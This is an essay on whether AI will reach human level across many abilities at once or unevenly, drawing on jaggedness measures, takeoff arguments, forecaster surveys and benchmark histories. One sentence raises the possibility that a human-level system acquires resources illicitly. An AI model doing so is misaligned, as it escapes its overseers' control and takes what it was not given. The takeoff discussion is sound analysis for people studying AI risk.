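# Will AI reach human level across many domains at once, or unevenly?

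## What "human level" means when abilities are uneven

"Human-level AI" usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people in ability. But people have many abilities, and an AI system need not acquire them all at once. One view, which draws on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that the first system to reach human level will already be superhuman in many domains, or will become so very soon after. The other view is that abilities will pass human level one at a time over years, as the uneven performance of today's language models suggests. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the phrase "starting high" for a bold version of the first view, in which the first general AI system will already be far above people on measures that matter. AGI, or artificial general intelligence,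 is a loose name for AI as broadly capable as people.

The disagreement matters mostly because it affects how much time people have to respond. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond people. Warning time is the time between clear signs of a dangerous or transformative ability and its full arrival. If the first human-level system is already well above people in many abilities, much of the takeoff may be over before anyone agrees that it has begun. If abilities arrive one at a time, people can watch each one come, though a warning about one may be little help in predicting the next. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, argues that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks.

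### Three meanings

In the strictest sense, a system reaches human level only when it is at least as good as a person at everything. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* online in 2014, adopted this meaning. It noted that because mental skills are diverse, the first machine to match people at all of them will in practice be much better than people at many, and so may seem more "very super-human" than "human-level".

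One can also judge a system by its average performance, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can be human-level on average while having strengths and weaknesses very different from a person's.

The remaining meaning of "human level" is that a machine can compete with a person for a job, so that an employer would choose it whatever it lacks. The Reading Group considered this meaning and set it aside as too hard to define precisely. Some companies will pay more for a microscope than for a worker, and farm machinery long ago took over work that once occupied almost everyone, but people don't mean microscopes or tractors when they talk about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) raises the case of machines that replace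 every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. If those machines fall short of human level, then machines could displace everybody without ever reaching it.

Forecasters still use the job meaning because it bears directly on employment and research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Under this definition, an AI's weaknesses delay the milestone only if they reduce its research output.

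Whichever meaning of "human level" one picks, it leaves cost unspecified. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can match a person at any cost from AI that can do so at the same cost as a person. Even the expensive kind raises questions about how people will respond and whether the system might acquire resources illicitly. Effects on the labour market and economic growth depend on the affordable kind. The standard also depends on which people the AI is compared with, since a typical adult and a trained expert can differ greatly in ability.

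### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the meanings of "human level" can differ. Suppose a line of AI systems passes the typical person at five abilities, A to E, in years 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10, and improves at each by one human standard deviation a year. The standard deviation measures how widely people differ. On a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

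| Ability | Year it passes the typical person | Standing in year 4.8 | Standing in year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +3.8 | +9 |
| B | 3 | +1.8 | +7 |
| C | 4 | +0.8 | +6 |
| D | 6 | −1.2 | +4 |
| E | 10 | −5.2 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 4.8 | 0 | +5.2 |

If we average its five abilities, the system reaches human level in year 4.8, when it is still worse at E than almost everyone alive. If we go by its weakest ability, it reaches human level in year 10, when the other four are 9, 7, 6 and 4 standard deviations above the human average. On a bell curve, only about one person in thirty thousand is at least four standard deviations above average, and no one is nine above. If we go by jobs, the date depends on which abilities the job needs. The system can compete for work that needs only A in year 1, for work that needs A, B and C in year 4, and for work that needs all five in year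 10.

Both views of arrival fit this system. Its abilities pass human level one at a time over nine years, and when it first qualifies under the strict meaning, it is already far beyond people at four of the five. No ability improves suddenly in year 10. How superhuman the system is at that point depends on how fast it progresses and how long the last ability takes to catch up. If E had reached human level in year 7, the lead at A would have been six deviations, or three if progress had also been half as fast.

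The strict meaning also depends on which abilities are listed. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of ten to twenty broad categories of human cognition, as well as occupational databases with 232 work activities or some 14,000 skills. A longer list will tend to include something AI is worse at, so AI will meet the strict standard later, though its average performance may not change much. If all 14,000 skills are required, the first system to qualify will almost certainly be superhuman at most of them.

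### The uneven-skills argument

AI Impacts calls the general argument behind this example "uneven skills". A task draws on many abilities, and a machine needs some minimum of each before it can replace a person. By then it should be much better than people at some of them. For instance, once self-driving cars are safe enough in all circumstances to be allowed on the road, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety could improve abruptly as the cars became common. The same could happen on a larger scale when a machine first matches people across a wide variety of tasks.

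AI Impacts was not persuaded that the uneven-skills effect is a reason to expect a discontinuity, meaning an advance well above the past trend. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. One kind of process often replaces another, and the effect should appear each time, but jumps worth more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare.

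People and machines can share a task, so a machine usually does not have to replace a person all at once, although the argument also assumes that it must. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars will bring no sudden jump in navigation. In the five-ability example, workers could hand A to the machine in year 1, B in year 3 and so on, so only the machine's ability at E would be new in year 10.

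AI Impacts admits an exception to this reply. A computer that is fast but cannot drive safely does not make a human driver faster, because the human still has to steer. If a task needs all five abilities to work together in one agent, it would get no benefit until year 10 and then the whole surplus at once. It is unclear how many important tasks are like this. The most likely examples seem to be long tasks that gain most from running at machine speed, without pauses for a person to do the parts the AI does badly.

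AI Impacts concluded that the argument fails unless someone finds an overlooked history of such jumps or a further reason to expect one from AGI in particular. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both offer reasons specific to AI.

### Measuring the unevenness

Jaggedness is how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern. People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues count a system as smooth if its peaks and valleys match those of people. Their jaggedness index puts a number on the departure. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ. Cap the result at some limit C in both directions (they suggest 3 as an example), so that one extreme score cannot dominate. The index J is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

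z = (x − μ) / σ, capped to lie between −C and C

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean of the capped scores. A value of zero means the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task, so a vastly superhuman system can still be perfectly smooth.

Morris and colleagues compare two Google models on two benchmarks, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the AIME, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). On the puzzles it scored 41%, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. These results give it an index of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages, for an index of 0.91, so it was both better on average and more even.

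Two benchmarks can only illustrate the method, as the paper stresses, and these two are hard to compare because the mathematics baseline consists of experts while the puzzle baseline consists of people in general. If both used ordinary adults, the mathematics scores would be higher and the models would look more jagged. The AIME also has only fifteen questions, so a perfect score earns about 2.5 deviations, and Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve. Some of the apparent smoothing may come from that ceiling.

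The cap also makes it harder to tell how superhuman the first human-level system will be. In the five-ability example, the spread between abilities never changes, so the index would stay at about 3.1 without a cap. With a cap of 3, it falls to 1.2 by year 10 and to zero by year 13, although A still leads E by nine deviations. The capped index is a reasonable way to show users where a model is unreliable, but it discards most of the surplus that the uneven-skills argument is about.

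### A floor or a continuum

Levels of AGI, an earlier framework from Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers, treats generality as a capability floor, the level a system reaches even in its weakest important abilities. The floor sets the system's rank on a scale that includes "Emerging", "Competent" and "Expert", and abilities above the floor are called spikes. Morris and colleagues expect a model whose floor is still at "Emerging" to have limited effects on society even if it is superb at mathematics, because most uses need some minimum of memory or planning. They also think that strong spikes could transform parts of society long before the floor reaches human level across all skills. It is unclear how high the floor has to be before the spikes start to matter, but they suggest that "Competent" might be enough.

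OpenAI has tended to avoid setting a fixed threshold for AGI. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", with progress likely to continue from there. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would agree that progress need not stop at human level, but a later OpenAI post conflicts with their views more directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company no longer expected systems to suddenly become superhuman, and expected steady, incremental improvement instead. That expectation also supports OpenAI's approach to safety, which is to learn from experience with existing systems.

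If AGI is a continuum, it is unclear when a developer has reached it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and in the same briefing welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term.

In November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Perplexity resembles the definition of human level as an average across abilities. A model's overall score can improve while one weak ability stays the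 same, so perplexity reveals little about its weakest abilities.

### What forecasters take the question to be

AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, thirteen years sooner than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts produced this forecast by fitting a probability curve to each of 1,714 answers and averaging the curves. On a separate question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, the combined answer was 2116, down from 2164.

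These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That looks like a misreading, since the researchers surveyed were answering about feasibility, not adoption. More probably, respondents pictured different things when they read "every task" and "every occupation", and few checked one against the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

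AI Impacts ran a newer round in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. So the 2023 answers remain the usual reference, although they predate three years of rapid progress.

A different panel, which gave its views in April and May 2026, used a demanding definition of AGI: the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was that most of the panel would agree by 2050 that such a system exists. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues forecast that their superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The two groups surely disagree about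 the pace of progress, but part of the 23-year gap arises because Lifland and colleagues were forecasting for one occupation and the panel for all mainly non-physical occupations.

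## The case for superhuman on arrival and the case for uneven arrival

The uneven-skills argument is weak on its own, so people who expect the first human-level system to be superhuman almost at once also rely on claims about minds in particular. The best known is Yudkowsky's claim that people differ little from one another.

### Village idiot to Einstein

In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky adds a mouse and a chimpanzee to this scale, puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, and extends the line far to the right. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences between them, and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram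 in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

As an argument about AI, this needs four steps:

1. People share one brain design, with small variations.
2. Those variations are tiny compared with the differences among possible minds.
3. AI moves through the space of possible minds at a pace that does not slow much in the human region.
4. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

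Yudkowsky states the first two steps in the essay and makes no claim there about speed. Step 3 is about how AI improves, so brain anatomy cannot settle it. Engineers building something quite unlike a brain might need a decade to reproduce a difference that took evolution a few genetic tweaks. But if slight differences between brains produce large differences in the ability to devise physical theories, slight improvements to a machine might also produce large gains. The speed depends on how much work each improvement takes, which the diagram does not show.

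Yudkowsky made the speed claim elsewhere. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined AI creeping up the scale of intelligence past mice and chimpanzees, seeming stupid throughout, and then going from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. He thought this exact scenario implausible, mostly because he did not expect self-improving AI to creep along at a steady rate. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky), he defined a "fast" rise as one taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

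*Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction, offers a slower version as its moderate case. In this scenario, some machines seem vaguely like a young child by 2047, machines are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065, and they are far smarter than Einstein by 2066. The whole process takes about nineteen years, and only the last part is sudden. The dates come from adding fifty years to those in the history of computer Go.

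### Human level as a waypoint

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that human level is not a natural stopping place for machines. He compares AI to a train that will probably pass through Humanville station without stopping. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer can fill a warehouse and run at billions of cycles a second. There is no obvious reason why a machine that matches people by different means would reach its limits at the same point.

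That leaves the pace open. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom expects the effort going into improving an AI system ("optimization power") to grow once the system reaches human level, because its new abilities will attract investment. He expects effort to grow faster still after "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also expects the system to become easier to improve (a fall in "recalcitrance"), and concludes that the passage from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he cannot exclude decades.

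Crossover does not guarantee an explosion, because growth depends heavily on the denominator, recalcitrance. Suppose that after crossover, effort is proportional to intelligence and equals cI. If recalcitrance stays at a constant R, intelligence grows exponentially, at the rate (c/R)I. If each improvement instead gets harder in proportion to the intelligence already reached, recalcitrance is rI, the factors of I cancel, and intelligence grows by a constant c/r each year.

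Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance include some easy gains, since a human-level machine could read the whole internet or its owners could buy more hardware. A commenter in the same reading-group discussion asks why developers would leave these gains untouched until then. Developers of language models took them early, training on a large part of the internet's text and on ever more hardware while the models were still well below human level by any of the usual meanings. This weakens Bostrom's case for speed but not the claim that machines will keep improving past human level.

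### From zero to a large value

The "starting high" argument relies on newness instead of speed. AI Impacts explains that AGI, as an especially new kind of thing, might take some important measure from zero to a large value in one step. For example, the first roller coaster took the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised a more interesting measure from zero, the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster. The first aeroplane did not go very far or fast, but it was forty feet wide from the start.

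Its objection is that important measures are usually related to broader measures with a long history. If AGI suddenly had a trait that could revolutionise the economy, a broader measure, the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too, and such jumps are rare. By contrast, the width of a flying machine can start high because hardly anything depends on it.

Sudden jumps are rare, but they do happen. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than conventional explosives, so the arrival of the new technology was also a jump in the energy density of explosives overall. People who expect AGI to be superhuman on arrival have to explain why it would resemble the bomb more than the aeroplane. One suggestion is that an AGI that works, but works badly, is impossible. AI Impacts replied that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than people, then people are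 working examples of a lesser one. Language models now look like another counterexample, since the early ones were broad and useful but often wrong.

### How long the crossing has taken

If step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument holds, machines should pass quickly through the human range, the span in one ability from a weak or untrained person to the best person. The histories in the table below come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020), which covers sorting photographs into categories. AI Impacts (2020) adds draughts and the video game StarCraft.

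| Ability | Lower end | Upper end | Years to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best person, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Above the best person | Over 30 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best person, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the most detailed record of machine progress. The first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about 800 on the Elo rating scale, a beginner's level. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, above the highest rating any person has held, and the best program was rated 3558 in July 2020. Ratings rose by about 43 points a year through the human range and 47 a year above it. The 1957 rating comes from a chart with no stated source, and ratings from computer matches and human tournaments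 are not strictly comparable. But the record shows no sign of a pause at human level, which fits Bostrom's view, or of a leap there.

The three-year figure for ImageNet is less impressive than it looks. The untrained level is the median of five people who tried the task, and the trained level is the better of two people who had practised it. Hardly anyone classifies these photographs for a living, so nobody knows what the best person could do.

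All these histories also measure differences in skill, while the distance in Yudkowsky's diagram is a difference in the design of minds. A chess beginner and a grandmaster differ largely in how much they have practiced, and the beginner's brain may be just as good. The slow crossings therefore don't count against steps 1 and 2, but they do count against the speed claim, because takeoff depends on what machines can do and not on how their designs compare.

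Progress has been much faster in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Epoch had once written that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts and that Astra's solution was close to his own.

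The scores in between suggest a steep climb more than a single jump. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%.

Some of that rise came from changes to the test. In November 2025, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch let models process ten times as much text while working on a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that in June 2026 Epoch corrected twelve of the fifty problems and removed seven. If none of those nineteen could have been answered correctly as marked, a perfect solver could have scored only 62% before the revision. Even on that assumption, the best model of July 2025 solved about 8% of the sound problems, so the models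 did improve.

FrontierMath Tier 4 covers only the top of the human range. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and Tier 4 contains the hardest ones, so almost everyone would score zero. The fourteen months AI took to cross this part of the range are therefore not directly comparable to the 49 years it took to cross the whole range in chess.

There is also plenty of room above human level. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 math problems that nobody had solved, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none.

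### Yudkowsky's revision

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. In his defence, he said the gap was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, and that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject.

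Five years is about sixty times as long as the month in his 2006 scenario. For anyone who has to prepare, that difference matters more than how short five years is relative to AI's history.

Some readers defended the chart by saying that its point had always been the vast space above Einstein, about which language models provide no evidence. Yudkowsky did not accept this defense and confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to cross the human range. Others thought it was too early to say he was wrong, because AI in 2025 still could not do many jobs unaided as well as the worst people in them. The two sides partly meant different things by "human level". AI had barely entered the human range in many occupations if the standard was being competitive for a job, but it had been in that range for some time if the standard was average performance.

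A more interesting defence is that language models are crossing the human range slowly because of how they are trained. They learn to imitate text that people wrote, which quickly brings them to roughly human ability. Going further is harder because text by ordinary people is easy to collect, but it is hard to find enough that shows how the best people think. If so, an AI that learned in another way might still cross the range quickly.

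Critics replied that measured progress shows no such slowdown. They pointed to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. It kept rising smoothly after developers stopped relying mainly on more training text, and if anything rose faster. The defenders answered that they were comparing a single training run, which takes a model from nothing to near-human ability in months, with later advances, each of which needs new research by people. Both descriptions can be true, because how sudden a rise looks depends on the period over which it is measured.

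FrontierMath gives the imitation account a little support. Mathematical answers are often easy to check, so a model can learn from its own attempts as well as from human text, and models spent only a short time near the top of the human range in mathematics, as the account predicts. But this also means that imitation is already becoming less of a limit on models where answers can be checked.

### Many tools instead of one ability

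Hanson instead treats "intelligence" as a name for an average over many mental tools, which people improve piecemeal. If no single insight improves them all, machines will overtake people one tool at a time, with the gains spread across many firms. He has also asked why the self-improvement argument did not apply to earlier tools. For example, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools, but this did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

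Yudkowsky's side can point to human evolution. People achieve far more than other apes, although their brains are closely related, which suggests that a modest change in design can improve many abilities together. AI Impacts finds this argument weak, though open to further research. Evolution was not selecting apes for engineering or mathematics, so their lack of both is little evidence of how hard the step to human ability was. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to better individual brains.

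Language models provide some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims that one model is state of the art in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science, which would be some evidence against the idea that each ability needs its own tools. But the model followed a long series of slightly worse ones from competing companies, much as Hanson would expect.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a related case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects developers to automate AI research and use the automated research to produce services, each superhuman at a bounded task such as translation or design. These services would come before general agents and remove much of the need for them. People could then use the services to prepare for any general agent that someone built.

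The order Drexler describes fits board games, where narrow programs were superhuman years before any general system was much use. It fits research mathematics less well, because the model that nearly completed Tier 4 is a general system that also fills in tax forms and searches for apartments. Developers seem to have found it cheaper to train one broad system than to build thousands of narrow ones.

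### Whether minds fit on one line

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, objected to the word "general". He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people cannot imagine the problems they are blind to. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that a person with unlimited pen and paper would still be hopelessly inefficient at solving most problems.

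LeCun's point about efficiency seems more useful for predicting how AI will arrive, because what a brain could learn in principle does not tell us which abilities a machine will match first. If people are efficient at some things and very inefficient at others, a machine built differently will probably pass them at some tasks much earlier than at others. Yudkowsky's essay also gives a reason to expect uneven arrival, even though it puts everyone at nearly the same point on a line. He writes that evolution adapted people to chase deer, and that a brain needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. Calculators passed people at multiplication long ago.

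The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), argue against placing intelligence on a single line. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and hold that no single number can summarise it without arbitrary choices about how much each goal and environment counts. Different weights will rank the same two minds differently. They expect AI to be "strange" by human standards, superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with odd mistakes even where it excels. On this view, neither a silly error nor a brilliant test score is good evidence of whether a system has general ability.

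A single line could still be a useful approximation if abilities mostly rise together. Evidence on whether they do comes from studies of a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is also about ranking rather than how fast abilities improve. An AI system could have a profile of abilities unlike any person's and still improve at everything within a year.

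## How uneven AI abilities are, and whether the gaps are closing

The unevenness got its current name from a 2023 experiment by researchers from Harvard and elsewhere on consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did better work on tasks within its abilities. On a task the researchers had chosen to lie just outside those abilities, consultants with AI got the answer wrong more often than those without it. The researchers called the boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged technological frontier". Morris and colleagues summarise the result as showing that how hard a task seems to people does not predict whether AI can do it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence".

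Later models overcame GPT-4's particular failures, but their abilities were still uneven. In 2024 the leading models correctly answered about half the questions in a PhD-level science test designed so that searching the web would not help, yet they struggled to identify whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

### Why some abilities lag

That example comes from Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, in which she gives four reasons for the unevenness. One is that models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers, as in mathematics and coding. Much of this progress comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward. Business strategy doesn't suit this method because years may pass before anyone knows whether a plan was good. Choosing summer camps for three children with different friends doesn't suit it either, because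 the task takes no great intellect but has no obvious scoring rule.

A model also needs the relevant information in a form it can read. Toner contrasts a code base, which is already text, with the job of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, work with guidance that may be out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. A system built to do this job for Georgetown would probably need rebuilding for anyone else.

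The other two causes are opponents and physical work. People try to mislead a model that deals with the public or serves an army, whereas scientists who use AI in their research want it to succeed. AI's obvious gap in physical work also affects jobs that people can do by video call. Toner describes a senior chemist who could advise a laboratory by phone, and doubts that an AI system without his decades of tinkering with equipment would do it well.

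These causes are better at explaining which jobs AI can do than why its basic abilities are uneven. In particular, they do not explain why models are bad at seeing, since checking a model's count of the objects in a picture is as easy as checking a sum. Morris and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the idea from 1988 that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation while low-level perception takes a great deal. Sight feels effortless to people because it evolved over such a long time. If that is right, part of the visual gap reflects how good people are at seeing, and more training on checkable mathematics would widen the gap.

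### Ten abilities scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic profile of AI abilities. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult on all of them. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability's 10 points are split among narrower skills. Visual processing, for example, has four points for perception, three for generating images and video, two for visual reasoning and one for scanning a complicated scene.

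| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
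| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories because it could not keep learning from experience and had to relearn its context in each conversation. The retrieval score stayed at 4 because both models recalled information fluently but often made things up. The speed score stayed at 3 because GPT-5 was fast with text and simple arithmetic but slow with images and sound.

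GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 overall, but its abilities were more uneven, with the standard deviation of the ten scores rising from 2.7 to 3.1. The true spread probably grew by more, because the scale stops at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 gets the maximum of 10 for mathematics, and a model that proves new theorems would get the same score. GPT-5's average was more than halfway to human level, but its lowest score was 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 out of 100 and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

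Hendrycks and colleagues also describe workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". The main one is to give a model a very long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so that a whole code base or project history fits into working memory. They consider this expensive and expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. How much it matters that a model relies on such workarounds depends on the meaning of human level. Under the strict meaning, a machine that rereads its notes still lacks a human ability, though an employer will not care as long as the work gets done.

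The project website from Hendrycks and colleagues lists no scores for later models, so this profile describes AI in 2025. More recent tests each cover a single ability, and they show some gaps closing much faster than others.

### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants, so researchers can distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that does it unreliably.

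In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several chances, they succeeded at least once in every family of questions. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a person or model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time.

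Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture can give the wrong answer even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The visual weakness does not seem to come from this selection, though. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses when it tested models on 2,876 short visual questions, ranging from reading text in images to tracking objects. The check that people could answer these questions did not depend on how models did.

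AI models have nearly caught up with ordinary people on text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social sense and verbal tricks, and they need only high-school knowledge. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's website used to say that people beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its makers have struck that out. With only nine people in the sample, a two-point lead is weak evidence that people do better.

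### Brittleness

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-ability profile, has long argued that odd errors reveal a deeper fault: neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and badly on problems further away. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes a similar case. It cites a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. In 2025 all the models they tested did substantially worse with the added details. GPT-4 did well on programming questions published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, which the essay takes as evidence that it had seen the earlier answers. The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people".

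If Marcus is right, high scores overstate how much of the human range AI has covered, because small changes to the questions would lower the scores. The late-2026 results support a weaker version of this claim. In about one in seven families of easy questions, the best models still make mistakes when given close variants or asked repeatedly. But they get nearly all the questions right on a first attempt, and most of the remaining errors are visual. Brittleness seems to shrink as training covers more ground, rather than being a fixed property of neural networks, and training has reduced it faster for text than for pictures.

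### Correlated scores and uneven profiles

AI ability may still have a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), which found that the capabilities of many AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. If one input raises many scores together, those scores should share a general factor. Epoch AI gives each model one overall capability score, which rose from 126 for the original GPT-4 in March 2023 to 153 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Such a score is informative only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

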